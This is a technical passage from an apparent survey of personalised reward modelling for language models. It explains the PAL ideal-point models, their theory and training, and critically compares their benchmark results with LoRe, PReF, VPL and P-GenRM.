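In PAL-A each person has one ideal point for all prompts, and f has to account for how the prompt changes what a good response looks like. PAL-B lets the ideal point itself depend on the prompt. Each prototype becomes a function g_k that takes a prompt and returns a vector of length one. Mixing these vectors with the person's weights gives

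z = w₁g₁(prompt) + … + w_K g_K(prompt).

A separate function f maps each response x to a vector, also of length one, and the person's utility for x is the inner product f(x)·z. A group that wants short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for advice therefore needs only one prototype.

PAL-B is still an ideal point model, although it uses inner products. All responses are equally far from the origin, so the response with the largest inner product with z is also the closest to z.

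Chen and colleagues call the squared distance in PAL-A the reward, so a lower reward is better. They remark in a footnote to the 2024 version that "cost" would be a more accurate name. Their formula for PAL-B keeps the same order of subtraction, although a larger inner product means a closer match. This does no harm in training, because the model can reverse the direction of every g_k. Defining utility as minus the distance makes a higher value better in both PAL-A and PAL-B.

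In PAL-B, but not in PAL-A, mixing prototypes can make a person's predicted choices noisier. The average of several vectors of length one is shorter than one unless they all point the same way, and a shorter z makes every utility difference smaller. Suppose responses lie on a half-circle, from the tersest at 0 degrees to the longest at 180, and two prototypes point to 30 and 150 degrees. Someone who weights them equally has a z of length 0.5 that points to 90 degrees. PAL-B predicts that this person likes medium-length responses best, but chooses less consistently than people who match one prototype. If the prototypes pointed in opposite directions, z would be zero and the person would be indifferent between all responses. Some people with mixed leanings may be less decisive, but others may have a firm preference for the middle.

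Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because they find it more natural for generated text and images and more reliable in their experiments. PAL-A can usually achieve competitive results but takes more effort to train well. It is easier to interpret, since each person has a single point to plot and compare with others.

### Training the model and adding a new person

Training uses comparisons labelled with the identity of the person who made them. For PAL-A, it goes as follows:

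1. Choose random starting values for f, the prototypes and everyone's weights.
2. Draw a random batch of comparisons, whoever made them.
3. For each comparison, average the prototypes with that person's weights to get their ideal point.
4. Compute the squared distance from the ideal point to each of the two responses, after applying f.
5. Compute a loss that is large when the response the person rejected is the closer one.
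6. Adjust f, the prototypes and the weights to reduce the loss, and return to step 2.

PAL-B replaces the prototypes with the functions g_k and the distances with inner products. Chen and colleagues store an unrestricted number for each weight and apply the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights stay positive and add up to one.

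In the example, suppose the person chose y, which the model gave a probability of 0.40. With a logistic link, the loss is 0.91. The second prototype favoured x most strongly, so its weight falls and the third prototype's weight rises. One gradient step of size 1 on the weights alone changes them from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.53, 0.15 and 0.32. This moves the person to (0.30, 0.64) and raises the probability of y to 0.67. Real training takes much smaller steps and updates the prototypes and f at the same time. Everyone's answers therefore help to place the prototypes, while a person's weights depend directly only on their own answers.

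Chen and colleagues train two sizes of model. The Tiny versions keep the pretrained model fixed and train only the small networks, the prototypes and the weights. The Large versions also train the pretrained model. For text summaries, the researchers set the learning rate of the weights 50 times higher than that of the small networks, to encourage people to move between groups during training.

Adding a new person takes much less computation, because only that person's K weights have to be learned. The weights start at random values, and gradient descent fits them to a few of the person's answers. In PAL-B, and in PAL-A with a linear f, the log-odds are linear in the weights, so the fit amounts to a logistic regression with K coefficients that must be positive and add up to one. A person who has not answered anything yet can start with the average weights of the people already in the model.

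The new person is somewhere in the triangle between the three earlier prototypes. If they choose the response at (0, 1) over the one at (1, 0), their weight on the third prototype is probably larger than their weight on the second. If they also choose a response at (0, 0) over one at (1, 1), their weight on the first prototype is probably above one half. These two answers narrow the person's position to a small part of the triangle, and the model can then predict their choice between any two responses, including ones nobody has judged.

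The weights do not necessarily measure membership in real groups. Prototypes at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) form a larger triangle that contains the original one. The person at (0.6, 0.4) then has weights of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but every prediction stays the same. Clusters of people's ideal points are therefore a better guide to the groups in a population than the prototypes, which may lie where nobody's ideal point is.

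### How many answers each person must give

Shared prototypes reduce the number of unknowns in the model. With a linear f, there are d(d + 1)/2 unknowns for the distance, Kd for the prototypes and K − 1 for each person. For 1,000 people in 100 dimensions, the average is just under 10 unknowns per person with five prototypes, compared with 105 with separate ideal points. About half of those 10 belong to the shared distance.

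Chen and colleagues prove a corresponding result for new comparisons by people in the training data. Their Theorem 1 covers only PAL-A with a linear f. It assumes that every person answers m questions, that both items in each question come independently from the uniform distribution on the unit sphere, and that there are fewer prototypes than people or dimensions. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and have a limited slope, and there are limits on the size of M and of the prototypes. If typical entries of these stay the same size as d grows, the excess risk is at most of the order

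√((d² + Kd + KN)/(Nm)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The three terms correspond to the distance, the prototypes and the weights. Once N is at least of the order of d², the bound becomes √(K/m), so the number of answers per person needed for a given excess risk is proportional to K. The bound of Canal and colleagues for separate ideal points becomes √(d/m) under the same conditions.

In 100 dimensions, an N of order d² means about 10,000 people. With that many people and five prototypes, (d² + Kd + KN)/N is about 6, compared with 101 without prototypes. However, the new proof has a constant twice as large and an extra logarithmic factor, so the bound as stated is weaker than the older one for these numbers. The theorem shows how the need for data grows, and the advantage of prototypes appears only when d is much larger than K.

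As with the earlier bound, predictions can be poor even when the excess risk is small. Here, that can happen if people's ideal points are far from any weighted average of K prototypes.

Theorem 2 covers people who were not in the training data. It makes the same assumptions about f and the items, and adds that the people in the training data and the new person come from the same population. The excess risk, compared with the best possible f and prototypes and the best weights for each person, is at most of the order

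√((d² + dK²)/N) + √(K/m).

Here the new person also answers m questions. The term √(K/m) is the error from estimating their weights, and keeping it small again requires a number of answers proportional to K. The other term measures how well the shared parts carry over to new people. It shrinks only when more people join the training data, not when the same people answer more questions, because a thousand answers from each of ten people are little help in predicting the preferences of an eleventh with different tastes.

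This bound also has large constants. With 100 dimensions, five prototypes and a loss whose slope is at most 1, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until the training data include about four million people. In simulations with five prototypes, predictions for new people were nearly as accurate as those for people in the training data after about 40 answers. That is far fewer answers than the theorem would require to guarantee such accuracy, but still eight times the number of prototypes, K.

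### Choosing the number of prototypes

The number of prototypes, K, limits how people can differ. With K = 1, everyone has the same ideal point, as in a pooled fit. With K = 2 and a linear f, everyone's ideal point lies on one line segment, so people can disagree in only one dimension, as in Coombs's model. Majority preferences then cannot form a cycle if nobody makes mistakes. Reproducing the cycle over items D, E and F takes at least three prototypes, because the three people's ideal points do not lie on a line.

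To show what happens when K is too small, Chen and colleagues simulated 100 people in two dimensions, each belonging to one of three groups and answering 100 questions without mistakes. They then fitted PAL-A with one, two and three prototypes.

| Prototypes | Where they ended up | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | near the centroid of the three groups | 72.2% |
| 2 | one near a group, one near the average of the other two | 84.0% |
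| 3 | near all three groups | 91.3% |

With one prototype, the model fits an average person who belongs to no group. Its accuracy is well above the 50% of random guessing because people in different groups agree about many pairs. With two prototypes, the model fits one group well and uses a compromise for the other two. In real data, small groups risk being fitted by a compromise, since placing a prototype near a large group usually reduces the total loss more. The 9% error with three prototypes comes from the fitting, because the simulated people made no mistakes and the model could have represented them perfectly.

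They also simulated people whose points were spread between the three true prototypes instead of exactly on them. A single fitted prototype again ended up near the centroid. Two fitted prototypes ended up close to two of the true ones, with neither near the third.

In practice, the number of groups, K, is unknown. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means fitting the model with several values of K and checking how well each fitted model predicts comparisons left out of the training data, again including some from every person. A developer who also wants to add new people should leave some people out of training entirely, then fit their weights to some of their answers and predict the rest.

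A second set of simulations tested this with text. For each personality it covers, Anthropic's persona collection contains 500 statements that a person of that type would agree with and 500 that they would not. Chen and colleagues created 10,000 artificial people for each of two to six personalities, such as an interest in art or in mathematics, and recorded which statements they agreed with. Accuracy rose to 100% as K reached the true number of personalities, provided that each person gave enough answers. Changing the latent dimension of PAL-B between 4 and 64 made little difference. With more prototypes, new people had to answer more questions before their weights were accurate, which is a reason to use the smallest K that predicts well. The artificial people all matched one of a few types exactly, so real annotators are unlikely to show such a clear stopping point.

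One prototype may be enough if the annotators followed a strict rubric, which is why Chen and colleagues used K = 1 for the Pick-a-Pic images.

### Putting each person in one group

A simpler approach assigns each person to exactly one group. In the ideal point model, this means giving one prototype a weight of 1 and the others 0. This requires fewer answers from each person, because the model only has to find which of the K prototypes fits best. If two groups give opposite answers to a question 95% of the time, a single answer to it identifies most people's group. But someone halfway between two groups is treated as belonging entirely to one of them.

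Clustering can also give each group its own reward model, with no shared latent space. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) describes an algorithm of this kind that Chanwoo Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. It fits K reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that makes their answers most probable. Each model then learns mainly from its own group, so a small group may have too little data to train its model. PAL instead learns f from all annotators.

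Shashidhar and colleagues tried clustering on the choices of 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned a vector for each annotator, used the vectors to split the annotators into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. A model trained on all the annotators identified the preferred summary in 52.1% of the test comparisons, and the two group models did so in 53.2% and 52.7%, all barely better than guessing. The paper doesn't give the first model's accuracy for each group separately, so we can't tell how much of the small difference comes from one group being easier to predict.

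It is also doubtful whether Shashidhar and colleagues found real groups. With vectors of length 8, the cosine similarity between annotators' vectors reached 0.80. But 21 annotators form 210 pairs, and we would expect about one in 210 pairs of random vectors of this length to have a similarity that high. With vectors of length 16, the highest similarity they list for the same number of annotators was 0.45, which random vectors would also produce. They describe their work as preliminary, and it provides little evidence about how well clustering would work with a stronger reward model.

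### People the prototypes cannot reach

Because the weights are positive and add up to one, an ideal point in PAL-A can lie only in the region between the prototypes, called their convex hull. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation for new people. In the example with three prototypes, the hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Suppose a new person wants responses that are both detailed and informal, with an ideal point at (2, 2). If the questions treat the two attributes alike, the model's estimate approaches (1, 1), the best fit within the triangle, as the person answers more questions. At that point, the model predicts that they prefer a response at (1, 1) to one at (2, 2) with probability 0.88, when the actual probability is 0.12.

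Such people need not have extreme tastes in any single respect. This person is unusual only in wanting both as much detail as the second prototype and as much informality as the third. PAL-B has the same difficulty across topics, because it gives a person the same weights for every prompt. Suppose one prototype represents conservatives who like brief answers, and another represents progressives who like long ones. A conservative who likes long answers matches the first on political prompts and the second on the rest, and no single set of weights can express this.

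Allowing negative weights would help in some cases. For instance, weights of −1, 1 and 1 put the person in the example exactly at (2, 2). But with negative weights, a few mistaken answers can also lead the model to place someone far away from everyone else. The model would still fail for someone whose tastes differ in a direction that none of the prototypes vary in. That person needs a new prototype. Chen and colleagues suggest updating the prototypes continually as people arrive, but leave this for future work. A developer can check for the problem by holding back some of each new person's answers and testing the model's predictions on them. If the predictions for someone stay poor as the model learns from more of their answers, the prototypes may not cover their tastes.

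### Recovering the distribution of ideal points

Sometimes a developer wants to know how a population's preferences are distributed without locating any individual, for example to see whether people form two camps or mostly gather in the middle. *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Tatli, Chen and Vinayak, 2024) studies how much of this distribution can be recovered from one answer per person. It assumes that the positions of the items are known and that people answer without mistakes.

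On a line, asking each person one question is enough to estimate the share of people in each stretch between midpoints. In Coombs's example with candidates at 0, 1, 3 and 6, suppose that 30% of one sample prefer A to B, and 45% of another sample prefer A to C. Then 30% of the population is to the left of 0.5 and 45% is to the left of 1.5, so 15% is in between. Each midpoint gives a cumulative share, and the differences between these shares give the share of people in each of the seven stretches. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked about each pair.

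In two or more dimensions, the share of people giving each answer generally isn't enough to recover how preferences are distributed. Two questions about different pairs divide the plane into four regions. If both questions split the population evenly, a quarter of the people might be in each region, or half might be in one region and half in the region diagonally opposite. These very different populations produce the same overall results. Asking more questions also creates more regions. Tatli and colleagues show that T questions give only T + 1 independent equations, while the number of regions in d dimensions can grow like T to the power d.

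Assuming that most regions are empty doesn't solve the problem, since the polarised population could occupy either pair of opposite regions. The shares are unique in some special cases, such as when everybody answers one of the two questions the same way. Then only two regions can contain anyone, and the answers to the other question give their shares.

We can still put limits on each region's share. If 80% of people are to the left of one line and 70% are above another, then the upper left region contains between 50% and 70% of people. Tatli and colleagues give a general version of these limits, with a margin for sampling error. With five questions and 10,000 people per question, as in one of their simulations, the margin on the upper limit is 1.7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

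The method selects one distribution within the limits by penalising differences between nearby regions, adjusted for the regions' sizes. This is reasonable if preferences vary smoothly, but it can hide polarisation. In the example with four regions of equal size, the penalty always selects the population with a quarter in each region, even if the true population is split into two opposed camps.

The experiments used colour preferences, film reviews and comparisons of five shoes, with 6,000 online workers judging each pair of shoes. The shoe results can be checked because some workers judged every pair, which showed which region they belonged to. The film data had no such reference. The theory assumes answers without mistakes, and the main simulations with a fixed error rate reversed only 1% of the answers, much less noise than one would expect from human annotators.

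*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the result of Tatli and colleagues to derive an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is a given response, and links this limit to the same ambiguity in pooled comparisons. If nobody makes mistakes, everyone whose favourite is A chooses A over every alternative, so their share cannot exceed A's lowest vote share against any alternative. This limit can fail when choices are noisy. In the earlier example with groups at −1 and 1, A was the favourite of 60% of people but won only 46% of its comparisons with B, because many people whose favourite was A chose B by mistake.

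More varied questions can remove the ambiguity in the ideal point model. For example, one population might be split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Questions whose dividing lines are the two axes split both populations in half, so they cannot distinguish the two. But a question whose dividing line runs through (1, 0) and (0, 1) has half of the first population, and none of the second, on the side away from the origin. If one could ask about every possible line, the shares on each side would determine the entire distribution, by a theorem that Harald Cramér and Herman Wold published in 1936.

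With inner-product utilities, all the dividing lines pass through the origin, and each splits both of these populations in half. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, representing each person by a unit vector and assuming that a question can test any direction. One answer per person then determines the average vector, and therefore the response with the highest average utility. In the earlier examples, anonymous comparisons could not reveal average utility because some people cared much more than others. Giving everyone's vector the same length rules out such differences.

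One answer per person is not enough to determine how much people's utilities vary around the average, so it cannot support a rule that avoids very unequal outcomes. Ge and colleagues prove that two answers from each person are enough to determine the whole distribution. In the example, one can ask each person which side of each axis they are on. Everyone in the first population is on the positive side of both axes or neither, while everyone in the second is on the positive side of exactly one. A single answer would also be enough if people said whether their preference was strong. The result for two answers also holds when people make random mistakes, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

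This also applies to PAL-B, because its responses all have length one and its dividing planes pass through the origin. If there are many prototypes, two answers per person would not be enough to find anyone's weights, but they can show where the population is concentrated. Tatli and colleagues suggest using such a distribution as a starting point for learning new people's preferences, which would let a model start from the common types of people instead of a single average.

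## How well the fitted models predict people's choices

Researchers usually judge a fitted model by its accuracy on new comparisons, meaning the share in which the response the person chose has the higher predicted utility. Guessing scores 50%, but even a perfect model scores less than 100% when people are inconsistent. In the earlier example with items A, B and C and groups at −1 and 1, a model with everyone's true ideal point would predict 89% of choices correctly if each pair came up equally often, while the pooled fit would predict 61%. An accuracy of 65% or 90% therefore means little without the accuracy of a single shared model on the same comparisons.

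Most of the tests measure accuracy separately for seen users, whose other comparisons helped train the model, and for unseen users. PAL learns an unseen user's weights from a few of their answers before predicting their choices.

### Summaries relabelled by length

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a variant of a 2020 dataset in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. Xinyu Li and colleagues had made the variant in 2024 to test personalised DPO, which trains a language model to adapt its responses to a vector for each user. They kept the ten annotators with the most comparisons but replaced their choices, so that a majority of the ten prefer the longer summary and the others prefer the shorter one. This left about 21,000 training comparisons, or 2,100 per annotator.

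Chen and colleagues used 31 other annotators from the original dataset as unseen users. They randomly assigned 70% to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, then relabelled their choices to match. Each unseen user gave ten answers. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of PAL, all built on a small language model, OPT-350M. Only the Large versions train OPT-350M further.

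| Version | Seen users, K = 1 | Seen users, K = 2 | Unseen users, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-A-Tiny | 50.0% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| PAL-B-Tiny | 51.5% | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL-A-Large | 61.3% | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B-Large | 60.0% | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Adding a second prototype raised the accuracy of PAL-B-Large from 60.0% to 92.8%. This is the most informative comparison in the table because both figures come from the same kind of network and the same data. It shows that PAL can separate two groups with opposite preferences.

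Personalised DPO scored 91.0% on seen users, 1.8 points less than PAL-B-Large. PAL-B-Large's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point over five runs, so its lead is small. However, PAL used a much smaller language model, with 352 million parameters in total, compared with 6.7 billion for personalised DPO.

On unseen users the gap was much larger, with PAL scoring 91.6% and personalised DPO 55.3%. Personalised DPO cannot learn a new person's taste from the ten answers, so it treats all new users alike and did no better than ordinary DPO, which scored 55.4%. The 36-point gap therefore shows the value of adapting to new people at all, but not that PAL adapts better than another method would with the same ten answers.

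The relabelling also makes the task easy. Nobody makes mistakes, and people differ in only one respect, which has two possible values. A program that counted words could tell which group a person belongs to from a single answer and then predict nearly all their other choices. This explains why PAL-B-Large gained almost nothing from more answers; its accuracy was 92.0% after a hundred. Its remaining errors probably come from estimating length imperfectly. Chen and colleagues report that using a larger language model gives about 97% accuracy on seen users.

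With OPT-350M, PAL-A-Tiny's accuracy was 52.9%, little better than guessing. Replacing OPT-350M with DistilBERT, another small model, raised it to 73.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT represents whole sentences better. That can't be the full explanation, because PAL-B-Tiny reached 79.5% with OPT-350M. Another possible reason for PAL-A-Tiny's low accuracy is that PAL-A used a single representation of the post and summary together, which may have made the summary's length hard to detect.

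PAL-A-Large predicted seen users' choices well, but its accuracy fell to 73.4% on unseen users. A hundred answers from each unseen user raised this only to 74.4%. Always predicting the longer summary would score about 71% if the 31 people had similar numbers of test comparisons. The model seems to have mostly failed to identify the minority who wanted short summaries, even after many answers.

### Images with and without a tint

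The second test used Pick-a-Filter, a dataset that Chen and colleagues made from people's choices between images in Pick-a-Pic. They split the people into two groups, which supposedly like warm and cold colours respectively. In some pairs, they tinted either the preferred image in the colour of the person's group or the rejected image in the other colour. When they tinted one image in every pair, PAL-B-Tiny predicted 95.2% of the choices and a single shared model predicted 75.4%.

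Each group dislikes the tint the other likes, so a shared model has to rely mainly on which image looked better before the tinting. Knowing a person's group is enough to predict every choice from the tint alone. Like the test on summaries, this test shows that PAL can find two sharply opposed groups when they exist, but it covered only users seen in training.

Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on the original Pick-a-Pic choices, where people rarely disagreed, and compared it with PickScore, a reward model from the dataset's creators. Many comparisons in the newer test set were also in PickScore's training data, so the fair comparison uses only the 7,804 that were not. On these, PAL-B-Tiny predicted 70.0% of choices correctly and PickScore 68.0%, after both were trained on the same version of the dataset. On the older test set, PickScore was slightly ahead, with 71.9% against 71.1%.

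Because PAL had only one prototype in this test, its small lead is no evidence that people's tastes in images differ. The lead must come from something else, such as the design or training of the network. Chen and colleagues stress that PAL learned 6.3 million parameters, compared with PickScore's 986 million. PAL therefore takes much less computation to train, but it still needs a large pretrained image model to compute the positions.

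In every test where a second prototype helped, the researchers had decided how people would differ. They chose summary length, image colour, and a personality type for the artificial people in the persona experiment. The only test on people's unaltered choices used a single prototype. These tests therefore can't show whether PAL can predict how real people disagree, so the evidence has to come from other researchers' experiments.

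### Three rivals

Most of these experiments compare PAL with one or more of three other methods. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each person a weighted average of B shared reward functions:

u(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + w_B r_B(x).

One function might reward detail and another politeness, but the model learns them from the comparisons without anyone having to name them. As in PAL, each person's weights are never negative and add up to one, and adding a new person only requires learning their weights.

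*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which uses the same formula but allows negative weights, so a person can have a negative weight on a function that rewards something they dislike. It also penalises large weights. PReF chooses which pairs of responses to ask a new person to compare. After each answer, it looks for the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far.

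Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of their formula, in which r_k(x) is the inner product of f(x) and g_k(prompt). PAL-A's choice probabilities are also a special case when f is linear, with r_k(x) equal to minus the squared distance from the response to prototype k. The methods therefore differ more in how they learn the shared functions and each person's weights than in which preferences they can represent.

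In variational preference learning (VPL), which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, one neural network converts a person's past answers into a list of numbers called a latent code. A second network uses the code to score a response. Adding a new person requires no fitting, because the first network computes their code directly. The disadvantage is that nothing corrects the code if the first network computes an inaccurate one.

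### Tests on people's own choices

Bose and colleagues compared all of these methods except PReF on two datasets of people's own choices and one with simulated users. Every method started from the same fixed representations from a pretrained reward model. For the pooled Bradley-Terry model, they learned one linear score on top of them.

The PRISM experiments used 643 seen and 643 unseen users, with fewer than four training comparisons per person on average. The summary experiments kept the annotators' actual choices and used 20 seen and 20 unseen users. Each seen user supplied 100 or 150 training comparisons, and each unseen user gave 50 answers. All figures are averages over 20 random splits.

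| Data | Users | Pooled fit | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | seen | 64.0% | 64.6% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| PRISM | unseen | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries, 100 per seen user | seen | 60.0% | 63.6% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
| Summaries, 100 per seen user | unseen | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Summaries, 150 per seen user | seen | 63.2% | 63.4% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Summaries, 150 per seen user | unseen | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |

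On PRISM, PAL predicted seen users' choices almost as accurately as LoRe did, but for unseen users it was less accurate than the pooled fit. Unseen users' choices may have been slightly harder to predict, since the pretrained reward model, which had trained on neither group, scored 58.8% on seen users and 57.3% on unseen ones. That would still leave about ten points of PAL's drop unexplained.

PAL's good result on seen users is also hard to interpret. PAL used a two-layer neural network, while the pooled fit used only a linear score, so some of PAL's lead of nearly seven points could come from the network rather than from modelling differences between people. Running PAL with K = 1 would have separated the two effects, but Bose and colleagues do not report such a run.

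On the summaries, PAL beat the pooled fit by four to five points with 100 comparisons per seen user. With 150, its lead shrank to about one point on seen users and disappeared on unseen ones. The extra data improved the pooled fit by three to four points, nearly as much as PAL had gained by personalising. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between random splits. LoRe's lead over the pooled fit also shrank, but stayed above two points.

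These accuracies are far below the 92.8% that PAL reached on the relabelled summaries. Real annotators are less consistent than a rule about length, and they differ in subtler ways. Nobody knows how much better a model could do on this data, because finding out would require asking the same annotators the same questions again.

### Tests on simulated users

Bose and colleagues also simulated 2,000 users with PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt. Each user's value for a response is a weighted average of the ten scores. In the most diverse version, each user places nearly all the weight on one reward model, so there are roughly ten types of user. Half of the users supplied 45 training comparisons each, and the other half gave nine answers each.

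In this version, LoRe predicted 94.3% of seen users' choices and 93.3% of unseen users' choices. PAL scored 85.0% and 86.5%, no better than the pooled fit at 86.3% and 86.4%. The pooled fit scores high because every comparison is between the responses that the user likes best and least of the eight, and the ten reward models often agree about those two.

The simulation follows LoRe's formula exactly, which gives LoRe an advantage. But PAL can also represent ten types of user, with one prototype for each, and the simulations in the PAL paper had groups of this kind. PAL's failure to improve on the pooled fit therefore suggests a problem with how it was fitted.

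Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL, using a language model to simulate 84 users. They defined seven attributes, such as length, each with two opposite traits, and gave every user two traits. Each new user answered 5, 10 or 20 questions. The table shows win rates, meaning how often a language model judge preferred the personalised response to the original model's response.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
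|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Shenfeld and colleagues call the figures win rates in the caption of the original table, but say in the text that they measured AUC, which shows how well the predicted rewards separate preferred from rejected responses. Chance is 50% on either measure, so PAL was only slightly better than chance.

PReF and VPL performed equally well after five answers, but VPL stopped improving after ten. Some of PReF's later lead could come from its choice of questions. In a separate experiment, PReF did as well with 15 answers to well-chosen questions as with more than 40 answers to random ones. If VPL and PAL used random questions, the table compares methods of choosing questions as well as models of preference.

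Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. After giving 15 answers each, the volunteers preferred PReF's personalised responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This result supports learning weights on shared functions, but it does not help to rank PReF, PAL and VPL because the test did not include the last two.

The evaluation of PReF also used PRISM, but PReF needs several people's judgements of the same responses, which PRISM hardly contains. Language models therefore supplied about 50 simulated judgements per prompt. On these data, with 40 answers from each new user, using more than six shared functions brought little improvement. This is a useful hint about how many functions to try, but it comes from simulated disagreement.

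### Results from 2026

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a benchmark from 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human raters considered both kinds of response accurate and relevant, but for meeting the user's wishes they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

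Ma and colleagues trained several personalised reward models on a different dataset and tested them on three groups of questions.

| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

PAL's accuracy on this benchmark is indistinguishable from guessing. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so there are no earlier comparisons from which to learn a person's weights, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt the personalised methods. In their main comparison, the reward models also received no information about the user's history. The test therefore doesn't measure how well PAL predicts choices when it can learn a person's weights from earlier comparisons, as it was designed to do.

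Even so, PAL should have done better than chance. The pooled fit, which also uses no information about the user, scored around 60%. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to an overlap between what the users wanted and what people want in general. The raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful, scoring them 4.3 to 4.6 on average, against about 4.9 for the others. A PAL model that gives everyone the average weights should be able to use these signals about as well as a pooled fit. Its score of 50% suggests that the adapted version had learned almost nothing useful, so this benchmark provides little evidence about ideal points.

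Several large general-purpose reward models, given no information about the user, did better than any of the personalised ones. Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the responses, scored highest at 76%. Giving reward models the user's raw history made them less accurate. Having another model first turn the history into a list of the user's likely wishes worked better.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward model on written criteria. A language model reads a user's past choices, describes what the person seems to want in the current situation, writes weighted criteria and scores the responses by them. The criteria can change with the situation, since someone may want short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation.

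P-GenRM also has user prototypes, but unlike PAL, it forms them by grouping users with similar written descriptions. It assigns each user to the nearest group and finds the most similar people in it. It then scores a response by adding the average score from several attempts at the user's own criteria to the average score under those similar people's criteria. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on personalised benchmarks, and about 3% more from the repeated scoring. These gains do not show which model of preference is better, because P-GenRM also benefits from the language model's knowledge and uses extra computation for every judgement.

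### Why PAL's results vary so much

PAL predicted choices better than a pooled fit when its developers tested it on groups they had constructed, but often did no better when others tested it. The most obvious explanation is a lack of data. PAL's developers had about 2,100 training comparisons per annotator for the summaries, while PRISM supplied fewer than four. PAL also has far more parameters to fit than LoRe. With ten prototypes or functions and 643 people, PAL has about 2.4 million and LoRe about 47,000, and there are only roughly 2,500 comparisons to fit them to.

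Scarce data cannot fully explain PAL's weak results. LoRe had the same four answers per person and still predicted 71% of unseen users' choices. PAL did no better than the pooled fit on the simulated users, who each had 45 comparisons, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that PAL was barely better than chance after 20 answers.

The training settings may have mattered more. Bose and colleagues ran PAL with its published settings, which came from the experiment with 2,100 comparisons per annotator. The learning rate for people's weights was 0.005, so with a common optimiser such as Adam, each update changes the numbers that determine the weights by roughly 0.005. Over a thousand updates can move a person from one prototype to another, but 45 updates would change each number by at most about 0.2. If Bose and colleagues also kept the single pass through the data, the simulated users may have stayed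 close to their random starting weights. LoRe learned new users' weights at a rate of 0.1, which is twenty times as high. PAL's slow learning would explain its results for the simulated users, but not why it predicted the seen users in PRISM so well from four answers each.

The choice of variant probably mattered too. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B, which did better than PAL-A in every comparison with two prototypes in their own experiment with summaries. But Bose and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both seem to have used PAL-A. When Bose and colleagues count PAL's parameters, they treat each prototype as a point with 4,096 coordinates, which fits PAL-A but not PAL-B. Shenfeld and colleagues describe PAL's reward as a distance, which also suggests PAL-A.

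PAL-A has trouble with unseen users even in its developers' own test, where PAL-A-Large's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 73.4% and hardly improved with more answers. Bose and colleagues found a similar drop on PRISM, and that the positions PAL gave to new people changed little as it received more answers. The cause may be the neural network that PAL-A applies after averaging the prototypes. The network makes the log-odds a complicated function of a person's weights, so gradient descent can settle on weights far from the best. PAL-B and LoRe avoid this problem because their log-odds are linear in the weights.

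Random starting values, which PAL always uses, are another possible cause. When a model learns the shared functions and everyone's weights at the same time, different starting points can lead to quite different solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues start PReF from a matrix factorisation of the table of users and comparisons. When they used random starting values instead, the results varied much more between runs, especially for new users.

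PAL, LoRe and PReF each came first, or very nearly first, in their designers' own experiments. This is to be expected, because researchers know how to tune their own method and tend to simulate users whom it describes well. Chen and colleagues simulated a few distinct groups, while Bose and colleagues simulated weighted averages of reward functions. Shenfeld and colleagues gave every method the same number of tuning runs, which reduces the advantage in tuning but does not remove the advantage of having designed the simulated users.

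The results give little reason to blame the ideal point itself. PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's model, but the restriction does not look severe. For example, if people vary along seven attributes, seven shared functions are needed when weights can have either sign, and eight prototypes are enough when weights must be positive and add up to one, as long as the prototypes lie far enough apart to surround everyone. None of the experiments changed the form of the utility while keeping the network, the data and the fitting procedure the same, so they cannot show whether people's choices follow distances or weighted sums more closely.

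### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would start every method from the same representations of the responses and give each one a shared network of the same size. Bose and colleagues did the first but not the second. Each method should also train on the same comparisons and get the same amount of tuning for each dataset, including tuning of the learning rate for the weights and the number of passes through the data. Settings that work with thousands of answers per person should not be reused unchanged when each person gave only four answers.

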